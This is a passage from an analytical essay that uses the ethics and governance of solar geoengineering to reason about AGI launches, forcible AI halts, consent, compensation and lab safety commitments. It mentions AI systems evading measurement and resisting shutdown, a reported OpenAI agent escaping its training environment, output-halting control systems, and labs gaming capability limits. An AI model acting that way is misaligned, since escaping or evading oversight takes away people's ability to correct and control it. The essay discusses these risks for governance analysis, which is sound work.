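In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) examines the claim that desperate countries would be justified in acting and that richer ones should help them through research. He rejects two versions of it. He adds that asking only whether the act is justified hides other things that matter morally. One of these, which he discusses in his earlier paper, is what the choice does to the person who makes it. He recalls the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis force a mother to choose which of her children will live. Many readers think she did nothing wrong but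 that the choice still ruined her life.

Some philosophers go further and argue that spraying could be impermissible even if it were the best option available. Svoboda (2015) discusses this as a prominent objection to the lesser-evil argument in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*. But if every alternative is also impermissible, the objection doesn't help a government facing a famine decide what to do.

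### Starting a flood to stop a fire

Scientists who study solar geoengineering sometimes point out that people are already changing the climate, and ask what could be wrong with changing it deliberately to make it safer. The philosopher David Morrow (2014) tests this idea against two common moral principles in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*. Holstein (2015) sets out the argument Morrow examines in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*. When humanity faces great risk, an act that reduces the risk is permissible as long as no feasible alternative would reduce it more and no moral constraint forbids it. Some form of solar geoengineering might reduce the risk more than any alternative, so it would be permissible if no moral constraint forbids it.

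This argument is more careful than step 5, since it leaves room for moral constraints. Morrow replies that such constraints may exist. He imagines a wildfire that threatens the edge of a city. The government can let it burn, or it can open a dam and put out the fire with a flood that destroys a small town the fire never threatened. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the government may release the flood only if it would prevent much more damage than it causes. Morrow thinks spraying is like the flood, because it starts a new process that threatens people who might otherwise have been safe.

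Morrow also uses the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm on purpose is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect. People who spray sulphur mean to change the climate, whereas people who burn coal change it as a side effect. He concludes only that geoengineering is harder to justify than its supporters assume.

Holstein objects that the story of the flood and the fire is a poor match because governments have a third option, cutting emissions. She also notes that governments subsidise fossil fuels, so they do more than watch the fire burn. These are good objections when applied to a rich country that has barely tried to cut its emissions, but they have less force for a country whose own cuts would make no noticeable difference.

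In *Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2014) suggests that spraying droplets resembles diverting a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. The danger comes from sunlight and greenhouse gases, and the droplets send some of that sunlight elsewhere. Many people think that diverting an existing threat is easier to justify than creating a new one. But if switching the trolley also sent splinters flying into a bystander, that harm would need a separate justification. Changes in rainfall are like the splinters, because they are side effects of the droplets.

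Neither principle clearly favours one camp in the AGI dispute. A lab that launches AGI to save the sick endangers healthy people whom the disease did not threaten. A government that bombs the lab endangers the lab's neighbours, most of whom had nothing to do with building AGI. Both create a new danger in order to avert another, so both need to show that the danger they avert is much worse.

### What consent could mean

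Under the Oxford Principles for governing geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people their work would affect, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong examines three possible meanings of consent.

Explicit consent means that each person agrees. Nobody could collect it from the whole world, people not yet born cannot give it, and nobody could opt out of solar geoengineering or AGI. Implied consent means inferring agreement from similar risks that people already accept. But this would require an objective way to compare risks, and experts who claimed to have one could make decisions for everyone else without asking. A lab could abuse this idea by arguing that anyone who drives a car has accepted the risk from AGI.

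Hypothetical consent means that people would agree to a decision under fair conditions, whether or not anyone asks them. Part of the problem is that this is the easiest kind of consent to obtain. If fair conditions already make a decision legitimate, the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. People with different ideas of a good life may also disagree about which conditions are fair.

Wong thinks it is an unwarranted leap to say that aerosol injection must be illegitimate because not everyone can decide on it directly. Citizens of a representative democracy accept many decisions that they did not make. He cites Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, who proposed a requirement of informed consent in 2009 and replaced it in 2013 with a requirement that decisions be made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. They looked for a better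 test of legitimacy after concluding that individual consent was unworkable, which under step 5 would be a reason to stop looking.

### Who pays for a drought

Suppose a country begins spraying, two farming regions abroad suffer droughts, and both demand compensation. The table gives invented figures for each region's average harvest, where 100 is what it would have been without global warming.

| | Eastern region | Southern region |
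|---|---|---|
| Harvest without warming | 100 | 100 |
| Harvest with warming and no spraying | 70 | 90 |
| Harvest with warming and spraying | 80 | 75 |
| Effect of spraying, compared with a warming world | Gains 10 | Loses 15 |
| Total loss, compared with a world without warming | 20 | 25 |

If the baseline is a warming world without spraying, the spraying country owes the eastern region nothing, because spraying improved its harvests, but it owes the southern region for a loss of 15. If the baseline is a world without warming, both regions have lost a great deal, but much of the loss is the fault of the countries that emitted the carbon dioxide. A spraying country with almost no emissions could reasonably say that it owes only the southern region's 15. A major emitter could not say this, because it also helped cause the warming. The eastern farmers could argue that repairing a third of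 the damage does not settle the rest of what it owes them.

Individual droughts are harder to attribute because they also occur naturally. Suppose the chance of a severe drought in a given year is 5% without warming, 10% with warming, and 15% with warming and spraying. Spraying is then responsible for a third of the droughts compared with a world that has only warming, and people are responsible for two-thirds compared with a world that has neither. Nobody can tell which droughts these are. A fund could pay every victim part of the loss, or pay in full whenever rainfall dropped below an agreed level, whatever the cause. The second method is simpler and would avoid years of argument between experts, but donors would also pay for droughts that people didn't cause.

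Real calculations would be less certain than these because climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier. Still, unlike extinction, this is a problem that money and courts can partly solve.

### Balloons, bans and a summit in Iceland

The best-known attempt to test the idea outdoors was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Its scientists wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected, partly because nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended that the team wait until it had talked to the Swedish public. Harvard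 ended the project in March 2024 without a flight.

The American company Make Sunsets took the opposite approach. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman released two balloons containing sulphur dioxide from the Mexican state of Baja California without asking for permission. He told *MIT Technology Review* that it would be morally wrong not to do this, which is the claim that inaction also harms people in its simplest form. In January 2023, Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. It complained that the company had given no notice and had no consent from the government or the surrounding communities. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate, so Mexico was objecting mainly to the way Iseman had acted. Make Sunsets now sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to pay for its releases. It has enough cash for another 13 months, according to Kloosterman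 (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. These laws are poor evidence of careful thinking about risk, because some of their supporters believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. The laws also offer little protection. Florida's ban stops releases over Florida, but droplets from another country's aircraft would spread across the world and cool Florida too. Similarly, a state that bans AGI within its own borders would still be exposed to the effects of AGI built elsewhere.

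Another company, Stardust, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and wants to sell them to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Selling to governments would let the company rely on their authority, but a government that bought the particles would still have to explain what entitled it to cool neighbouring countries.

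International talks have achieved little. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that large-scale geoengineering should not take place without an adequate scientific basis and an assessment of its risks. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. The second, in 2024, originally proposed that a group of experts study the technology, but African states and several others wanted an agreement not to use it.

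Researchers are divided too. Hundreds signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which called for an end to public funding of research in the field. *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on Solar Geoengineering* calls for effective international governance and public participation before any American research programme goes ahead. By contrast, *The Dark Sun Network* proposes building global rules from the bottom up, starting with American environmental laws, even though many people would see this as another case of the United States acting alone. The rules are meant to protect other countries from domination.

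Attitudes toward solar geoengineering changed during 2026. In October, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The United Nations now acknowledges that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the summit, told Heatmap News that the world had passed every reasonable threshold at which existing methods could lead to a safe climate. But the participants remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Kushnir writes in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world has not decided whether to use the technology and lacks the measuring tools needed for any decision.

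The harm of inaction has persuaded more people to support research, but no government or international body has accepted it as a reason to let someone cool the planet without a wider decision. Mexico did not accept it even for the launch of two balloons. This is encouraging for people who believe in procedural constraints, but the evidence is only moderately strong. No government has yet faced a climate emergency so severe that spraying looked like its last hope, and principles are easier to defend before that happens.

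### Lessons for AGI

Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, which would have released a few bags of dust, while AI companies whose own researchers put the risk of extinction above 10% have kept training new models. The critics of SCoPEx may have been too strict, since a harmless experiment could have given everyone better information about whether spraying was safe. But anyone who thinks Harvard should have consulted the Saami about a balloon experiment will find it hard to explain why AI companies can build superintelligence without consulting anyone.

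Weitzman's rule also has an equivalent for AGI. If launching too early is worse than launching too late, a launch should require a large majority, and a smaller group should be able to stop it. Barnett would weigh the two errors the opposite way. The two sides would do best to agree on a voting rule before any lab is ready to launch because, by Weitzman's reasoning, the leading lab will never accept a strict rule once it knows that the rule applies mainly to itself.

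However, Weitzman's voters choose an amount of cooling, and they can change it. They could begin with a tenth of a degree, compare the results with the models' predictions, and gradually stop if the monsoon weakened. Small effects would be hard to distinguish from natural variation, but scientists have at least observed the effects of Pinatubo's eruption. Developers can also increase an AI's abilities in stages and learn something at each one. But they have no comparable observations of superintelligence, and at some unknown stage the system may be able to prevent anyone from turning it down. Unlike sulphur droplets, an AI could acquire goals, evade measurement and resist being shut down.

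For the same reason, Horton's argument gives little reassurance about an AGI launch. Other countries can keep pressing a government to stop if it has to send up aircraft every day for decades. They would have no such opportunity if a superintelligence escaped and no longer needed its maker. Labs also have more reason to race than any free driver has to spray, because a company that builds a controllable AGI can expect enormous profits and power, while a country that cools the planet cannot keep the benefit for itself.

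A global halt resembles spraying more closely than a launch does, because governments would have to maintain it for years against opposition and could reverse it. Horton's doubts about lasting unilateral action therefore apply to a halt that one state imposes by force. A halt could also have a termination shock. If companies kept accumulating chips and better algorithms while they waited, a sudden collapse of the agreement could produce several years' worth of AI progress in a few months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce this danger by restricting both chips and research. Its members would also need a plan for ending the halt gradually, as they would with spraying.

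## Procedural constraints that need no one's prior consent

A government that halted AGI without authorisation could still plan a gradual end to the halt. Similarly, the detective in the town without a judge could tell the man he locked up why he was doing it, use no more force than he needed, release him in the morning and explain himself once the town had a court. He needed nobody's permission to do these things, so the lack of a judge didn't excuse him from doing them.

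At least seven requirements of this kind could apply to AGI. The table shows what they would require of the lab in Westria, which puts the risk from its own AGI at 5%, and of Norland, which puts the risk from any AGI at 80% and wants to bomb the labs.

| Requirement | What the lab would have to do | What Norland would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice and reasons | Announce the launch and publish its argument for 5% | Announce its intentions and publish its argument for 80% |
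| Let outsiders check the estimates | Give reviewers access to the model and the test results | Show reviewers its intelligence about the labs |
| Prefer steps that can be reversed | Run the AGI in isolation before connecting it to anything | Block chip shipments before destroying buildings |
| Use the least force that works | Build the least dangerous system that would do the job | Disable computers before killing people |
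| Keep no lasting control | Give up any power over others that AGI brings | Give up its power over other countries' chips and laboratories |
| Set an end date | Stop running the system unless others renew permission | Lift the halt unless others renew it |
| Accept later review and penalties | Open its records and pay for any harm | Open its records and pay for any harm |

Each requirement asks something of both actors, but some are much harder on one than on the other.

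### Warning people and letting them check

A lab that has already estimated its risk can write down its reasons in a few days. The warning itself may be a much greater burden. If Norland announces an attack a month ahead, the labs will move their computers, and if the lab announces a launch date, Norland will know how long it has to attack. Even routine disclosure can help rivals. When Pachocki published measurements of OpenAI's models in November 2026, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his judgement that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

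An actor that really depends on surprise could leave its reasons, sealed and dated, with a neutral government. This would prevent it from inventing better reasons afterwards, but nobody could talk it out of a mistake before it acted.

Notice gives other people time to object, take shelter or offer a deal. Westria, for example, might have offered the inspected halt that all three actors should have preferred by their own figures. But notice does not stop a sincere actor such as Norland, which would honestly write down 80%.

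An outside check takes longer. Suppose reviewers spend 30 days on the lab's safety argument, and keep the earlier, generous assumption that a successful AGI would immediately end all death. At 170,000 deaths a day, 5.1 million people would die during the review. A 0.064% chance of extinction has the same expected death toll, so the review would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

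A lab in a race also has to consider its rival. If the review found a fault and cut the lab's risk from 5% to 4%, the delay would be worthwhile by the lab's own figures unless it gave the careless rival more than a one-in-11 chance of reaching AGI first. That could happen in a very close race. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

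Reviewers would find it much harder to change Norland's decision. Norland expects bombing to kill 500 million people, the same expected toll as a 6.25% chance of extinction. Even if reviewers convinced it that the risk of extinction was 20%, a quarter of its own estimate, it would still calculate that bombing was the less harmful option. So a check that only corrects estimates may restrain a moderate actor but not an extreme one. To restrain Norland, the reviewers would need the power to refuse, or at least a duty to ask whether Norland had seriously tried anything else.

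### Which steps can be reversed

An actor does not have to doubt itself to prefer reversible steps. If Norland blocks chip shipments and turns out to be wrong, it can release the chips and pay for the delay.

Both sides can twist the requirement, though. Norland will argue that it must bomb because extinction is irreversible, and the lab will say the same about letting a careless rival win. To be useful, the requirement has to compare the steps an actor could take itself, not the disasters the actor predicts if it does nothing.

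Builders can make some steps more reversible. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output stops too. The design is sensible, but it can't recall a model copied outside the company or make someone forget a dangerous discovery. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in September an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training it, and that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. A lab can undo less as it moves a model from an isolated computer to its staff and then to the public, so each move should require more evidence than the last.

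Governments can reverse some effects of a halt by returning the chips and letting researchers go back to work. But they can't bring back the patients who died in the meantime, and they may not want to lift the halt. A body that inspects every large data centre and tracks the world's AI researchers will have staff, a budget and a great deal of power, all of which depend on the danger continuing. It could also spy on political opponents while looking for illegal computers.

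Suppose each year of a halt carries a 2% chance that the people who run it become impossible to remove. The cumulative chance is about 18% after ten years and 64% after 50. The 2% is invented, but a halt that is easy to reverse in its first year could be much harder to reverse in its thirtieth.

This counts against long halts less than it might seem, since racing can entrench power too. A company or government that won the race and controlled a superintelligence might never face a serious challenge again. Bad governments also sometimes fall, while extinction is permanent. Still, supporters who call a halt the reversible option have to say how long it will last and who could end it.

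Storing seized chips instead of destroying them makes a halt easier to reverse, but it also makes cheating easier, because a government that leaves the agreement can take the chips back. Sharing the inspections among countries that distrust one another would make it harder for any of them to abuse the system, but it would also slow the inspectors down.

### Milder measures and surprise

Training a model coerces nobody, so a requirement to use the least force, taken literally, would restrain only the people who want to stop the lab. To restrain labs too, the requirement has to limit danger as well as force. A lab that says it wants to cure cancer would then have to explain why a narrower medical system would not be enough.

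Norland would have to try milder measures first, and these might make its position worse. Suppose it could sabotage the labs' computers, with a 60% chance of ending the danger and a 5% chance of starting the war. If sabotage failed, Norland could still bomb. By Norland's figures, sabotage first would cause 300 million expected deaths, compared with 500 million from bombing immediately. But if a failed attempt drove the labs into hiding and halved the chance that bombing would work, the expected toll would rise to about 1.5 billion.

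So the case for the milder measure depends on whether Norland needs surprise. A government that already wants to bomb will be tempted to assume it needs surprise. It should have to support that claim with evidence, as Saunders requires of people who say secrecy prevents them from consulting anyone.

The requirement would not stop Norland from acting on a mistaken estimate, but it would often make the mistake much less deadly, since people can replace a sabotaged computer.

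### Acting without settling the future

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, believes a small group may have to carry out a pivotal act. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He also expects a committee would do the job badly, judging by how committees run institutions today.

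But Soares considers it morally imperative that this group does not directly decide how the future goes. If the Romans had been able to make their moral beliefs permanent, he argues, slavery might still be normal, and he sees no reason to think that our own moral progress is complete. He thinks the group should therefore end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for people's values to improve, since people can take as long as they need once nobody can destroy the world with AGI.

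This limit hardly hinders action under time pressure, because it applies mainly after the emergency. It is also demanding, because a lab that had melted the world's GPUs could not go on to choose the world's laws, however good its choices might be.

It is hard to know when the emergency is over. Factories can make new GPUs, so a group that melted the old ones would have to keep watching the factories, perhaps for decades. Even if the group sincerely believed throughout that it was only guarding against the danger, everyone else would still be living under its control.

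Soares is optimistic partly because all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. He also thinks that anyone who managed to align a superintelligence would have shown unusual competence and good sense. This is weak evidence about how those people would behave with power. Yudkowsky's own idea of "corrupted hardware" is a reason to distrust even sincere intentions. The people who end up in charge may also be executives or generals rather than alignment researchers.

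Handing over power isn't morally neutral either. Someone whose main concern is preventing suffering could object that a future left free could include torture. The group would have to decide whether to rule out torture before handing over power, and either decision would shape the future.

The group could make its promise more credible by naming its successors and dividing control of its AI among several institutions before using the AI, though it might not have time. Even a credible promise would not prevent a mistaken pivotal act, but it would stop the people who made the mistake from ruling everyone else afterwards.

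### Powers that expire

An end date restrains an actor who always thinks the danger continues, but only if somebody else controls the renewal. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat was assassinated in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012.

Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60% of the members. An AGI halt could work similarly. A small group of states might start a short one, but continuing it would require more and more countries to agree.

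Setting an end date for a halt has a drawback in a race, because companies can prepare for that day. To avoid a sudden surge in development, the restrictions would have to loosen gradually from that date.

Builders are harder to bind with an end date. It is useless for a launch that nobody can undo, because an escaped superintelligence will not stop when the lab's permission runs out. But a regulator could make permission to train or run weaker models expire every six months, and a lab would then have to make its case again with new evidence.

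If a halt had an end date a few months away, the government that started it would have to persuade others to continue it. Without an end date, opponents would have to persuade or force the government to stop. An end date still wouldn't prevent a mistaken government from starting a halt.

### Breaking the law openly

Officials who act without authority can also agree to answer for it afterwards. The legal scholar Oren Gross argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials who face a catastrophe may break the law if they believe they have to, provided they publicly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to forgive them. For example, a legislature can protect them from lawsuits, or an executive can pardon them. If the public refuses, they may lose their jobs or go to prison.

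Gross would rather have officials break the law and face the public's judgment than have the law interpreted so loosely that it permits whatever an emergency seems to require, because the looser interpretation tends to outlast the emergency. Under his model, the prohibition stays in place, and officials who break it can't know beforehand whether the public will forgive them. That uncertainty should make them hesitate unless they are very sure.

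Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861. He suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, without first asking Congress. He defended the decision to Congress that July, and in 1863 Congress passed a law authorising suspension.

Gross's model causes little delay, since officials can act first. But it works best against people who have doubts, and Norland's leaders have none. They think everyone will probably die if they hold back, so the threat of prison will hardly deter them. Norland's voters would also be judging an attack whose victims lived mostly in Westria.

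A frightened public may forgive too much even when the victims are fellow citizens. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress apologised and compensated the surviving internees only in 1988.

Gross's model fits the lab even less well. In most places no law forbids launching an AGI, so the lab would have nothing to confess and no need for a pardon. The model could restrain builders only if legislatures first made an unapproved launch illegal.

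### Review before and after an attack

Buchanan and Keohane address the problem of foreign victims in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Preventive force is force against a threat that is neither under way nor imminent, which describes most possible attacks on an unfinished AGI. Buchanan and Keohane think such force can be justified, but only within institutions that hold states to account both before and after they use it.

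A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found the attack unjustified, the attackers would face penalties, such as compensating the country they had attacked. If the investigators found it justified, states that had opposed it would have to contribute to the costs. A state that could not get a decision from the Council could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

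Buchanan and Keohane's procedure would require Norland to convince people outside Norland, which is a much better safeguard than its own voters' approval. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is weaker on this point, since it lets a member strike first and face review later. But Buchanan and Keohane's procedure could take months and would give the labs plenty of warning. They designed it for threats that are not imminent, so it would suit an attack on a lab years from AGI better than an attack on one about to launch.

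The investigators would also struggle to reach a verdict. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search for the weapons the invaders had cited as their reason, and they found no stockpiles. Investigators could not learn from the ruins of a data centre whether an AGI would have killed everyone if it had been finished. They could check whether the lab was as close to AGI as Norland had said, and whether its safeguards were as poor. But they could not test the 80% figure, so both countries could go on believing they had been right about it.

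### If nobody is left to investigate

Later review does little to protect against a mistake that kills everyone, because courts can only examine launches that humanity survived. If reviewers judged only by results, they would usually find that the lab's gamble had succeeded, even if it had taken a 50% risk of extinction.

Courts could judge the lab's decision by what it knew at the time rather than by the outcome, as they already do with drunk drivers who get home safely. But the threat of punishment would deter a lab only if it expected that courts could still punish it, and a company whose AGI had just made it the most powerful organisation on Earth might ignore them.

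Most attacks on data centres would leave plenty of people to hold an inquiry, though a nuclear war might not. Later review therefore restrains those who try to halt AGI more than those who build it, even though a builder's worst mistake would be harder to survive. The more likely a mistake is to leave nobody to investigate it, the more of the investigation has to happen before anyone acts, so treating the two groups fairly would mean demanding more of builders in advance.

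A regulator could also impose some penalties before any catastrophe, such as fining a lab for hiding a near miss or withdrawing its licence for skipping a test. Even if the lab sincerely believed the test was unnecessary, the regulator would not have to prove it wrong.

### What the labs have offered

Companies are starting to adopt some of these requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each advance in ability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

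By November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before its staff could use a research model and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for each stage. These stages roughly follow the order in which mistakes become harder to reverse. The protections are also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, which will be a burden for a company in a close race.

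Whether the reviews could stop a mistaken chief executive depends on who makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, the company's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

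Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what the penalty would be for breaking it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is fair to the proposal as it stands, but too harsh on the idea. If someone specified the first limit, an inspector and a penalty, the limits would restrain even a lab that was sure it could safely exceed them.

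The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki had proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each lab stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further.

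Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Labs could game it, and it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

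These objections are especially worrying for a sincere actor, because a lab could stay within the limit, believe it was being careful, and still produce much more dangerous models. Kaplan's objections are a reason to add other measurements, including tests of the finished model, but not to abandon the limit.

### What an outsider can enforce

OpenAI's reviews are promises to itself, and the proposed limits would be promises among competitors. Outside assessors who work inside a company look more independent. OpenAI's first assessors came from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. At Anthropic, assessors will also monitor figures such as the share of the company's research done by AI, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding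 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such arrangements work without the force of government. Amodei compares the assessors to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because governments require them. Karpf quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. He expects assessors who earn a fraction of what their neighbours do to apply for jobs at the company they are assessing.

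OpenAI's procedures include cooling-off periods, which may help with the last problem. An assessor without legal power can also do some good by telling the public that something is wrong. But Karpf is right that a bank that could send its supervisor home would not be under much supervision. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would answer part of Karpf's objection.

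California already has a law that outsiders can enforce, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that matches its safety practices to this law and to European rules. According to TensorFeed, each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so the maximum penalty for a violation is about what two or three new employees earn in a year.

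The law may also miss some important models. It covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer. His figures may not count training in the same way as the law does, however.

| Check | Who can weaken or overrule it | What outsiders can do if a company ignores it |
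|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews | OpenAI's leaders | Criticise the company, if they find out |
| Embedded assessors | The company that invited them | Publish their findings or leave |
| Agreed limits on capability | The labs that agree to them | Nothing yet, since the proposal names no penalty |
| SB 53 | Legislators | Seek a penalty through the state |
| Lawsuits for negligence | Courts and legislators | Claim damages, if anyone survives to do so |

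Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough, because a company's incentives would still not match the harm it could cause. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid killing a billion people than to avoid killing enough to bankrupt it.

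Mandatory checks may become more common. OpenAI says it supports binding national safety rules and several California bills, including two on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Bores has complained about the company's record on mandatory audits, so its support for particular bills is better evidence than its support for the principle.

Governments that want to halt AGI by force face even weaker outside enforcement than the labs, which California can penalise. A nuclear power is hard to penalise, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto action against themselves. Other people can still refuse to cooperate. Norland needs pilots, allies and airspace, just as the lab needs engineers, electricity and chips. If Norland has published its reasons and rejected every outside check, an ally deciding whether to open its airspace at least knows what it would be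 supporting.
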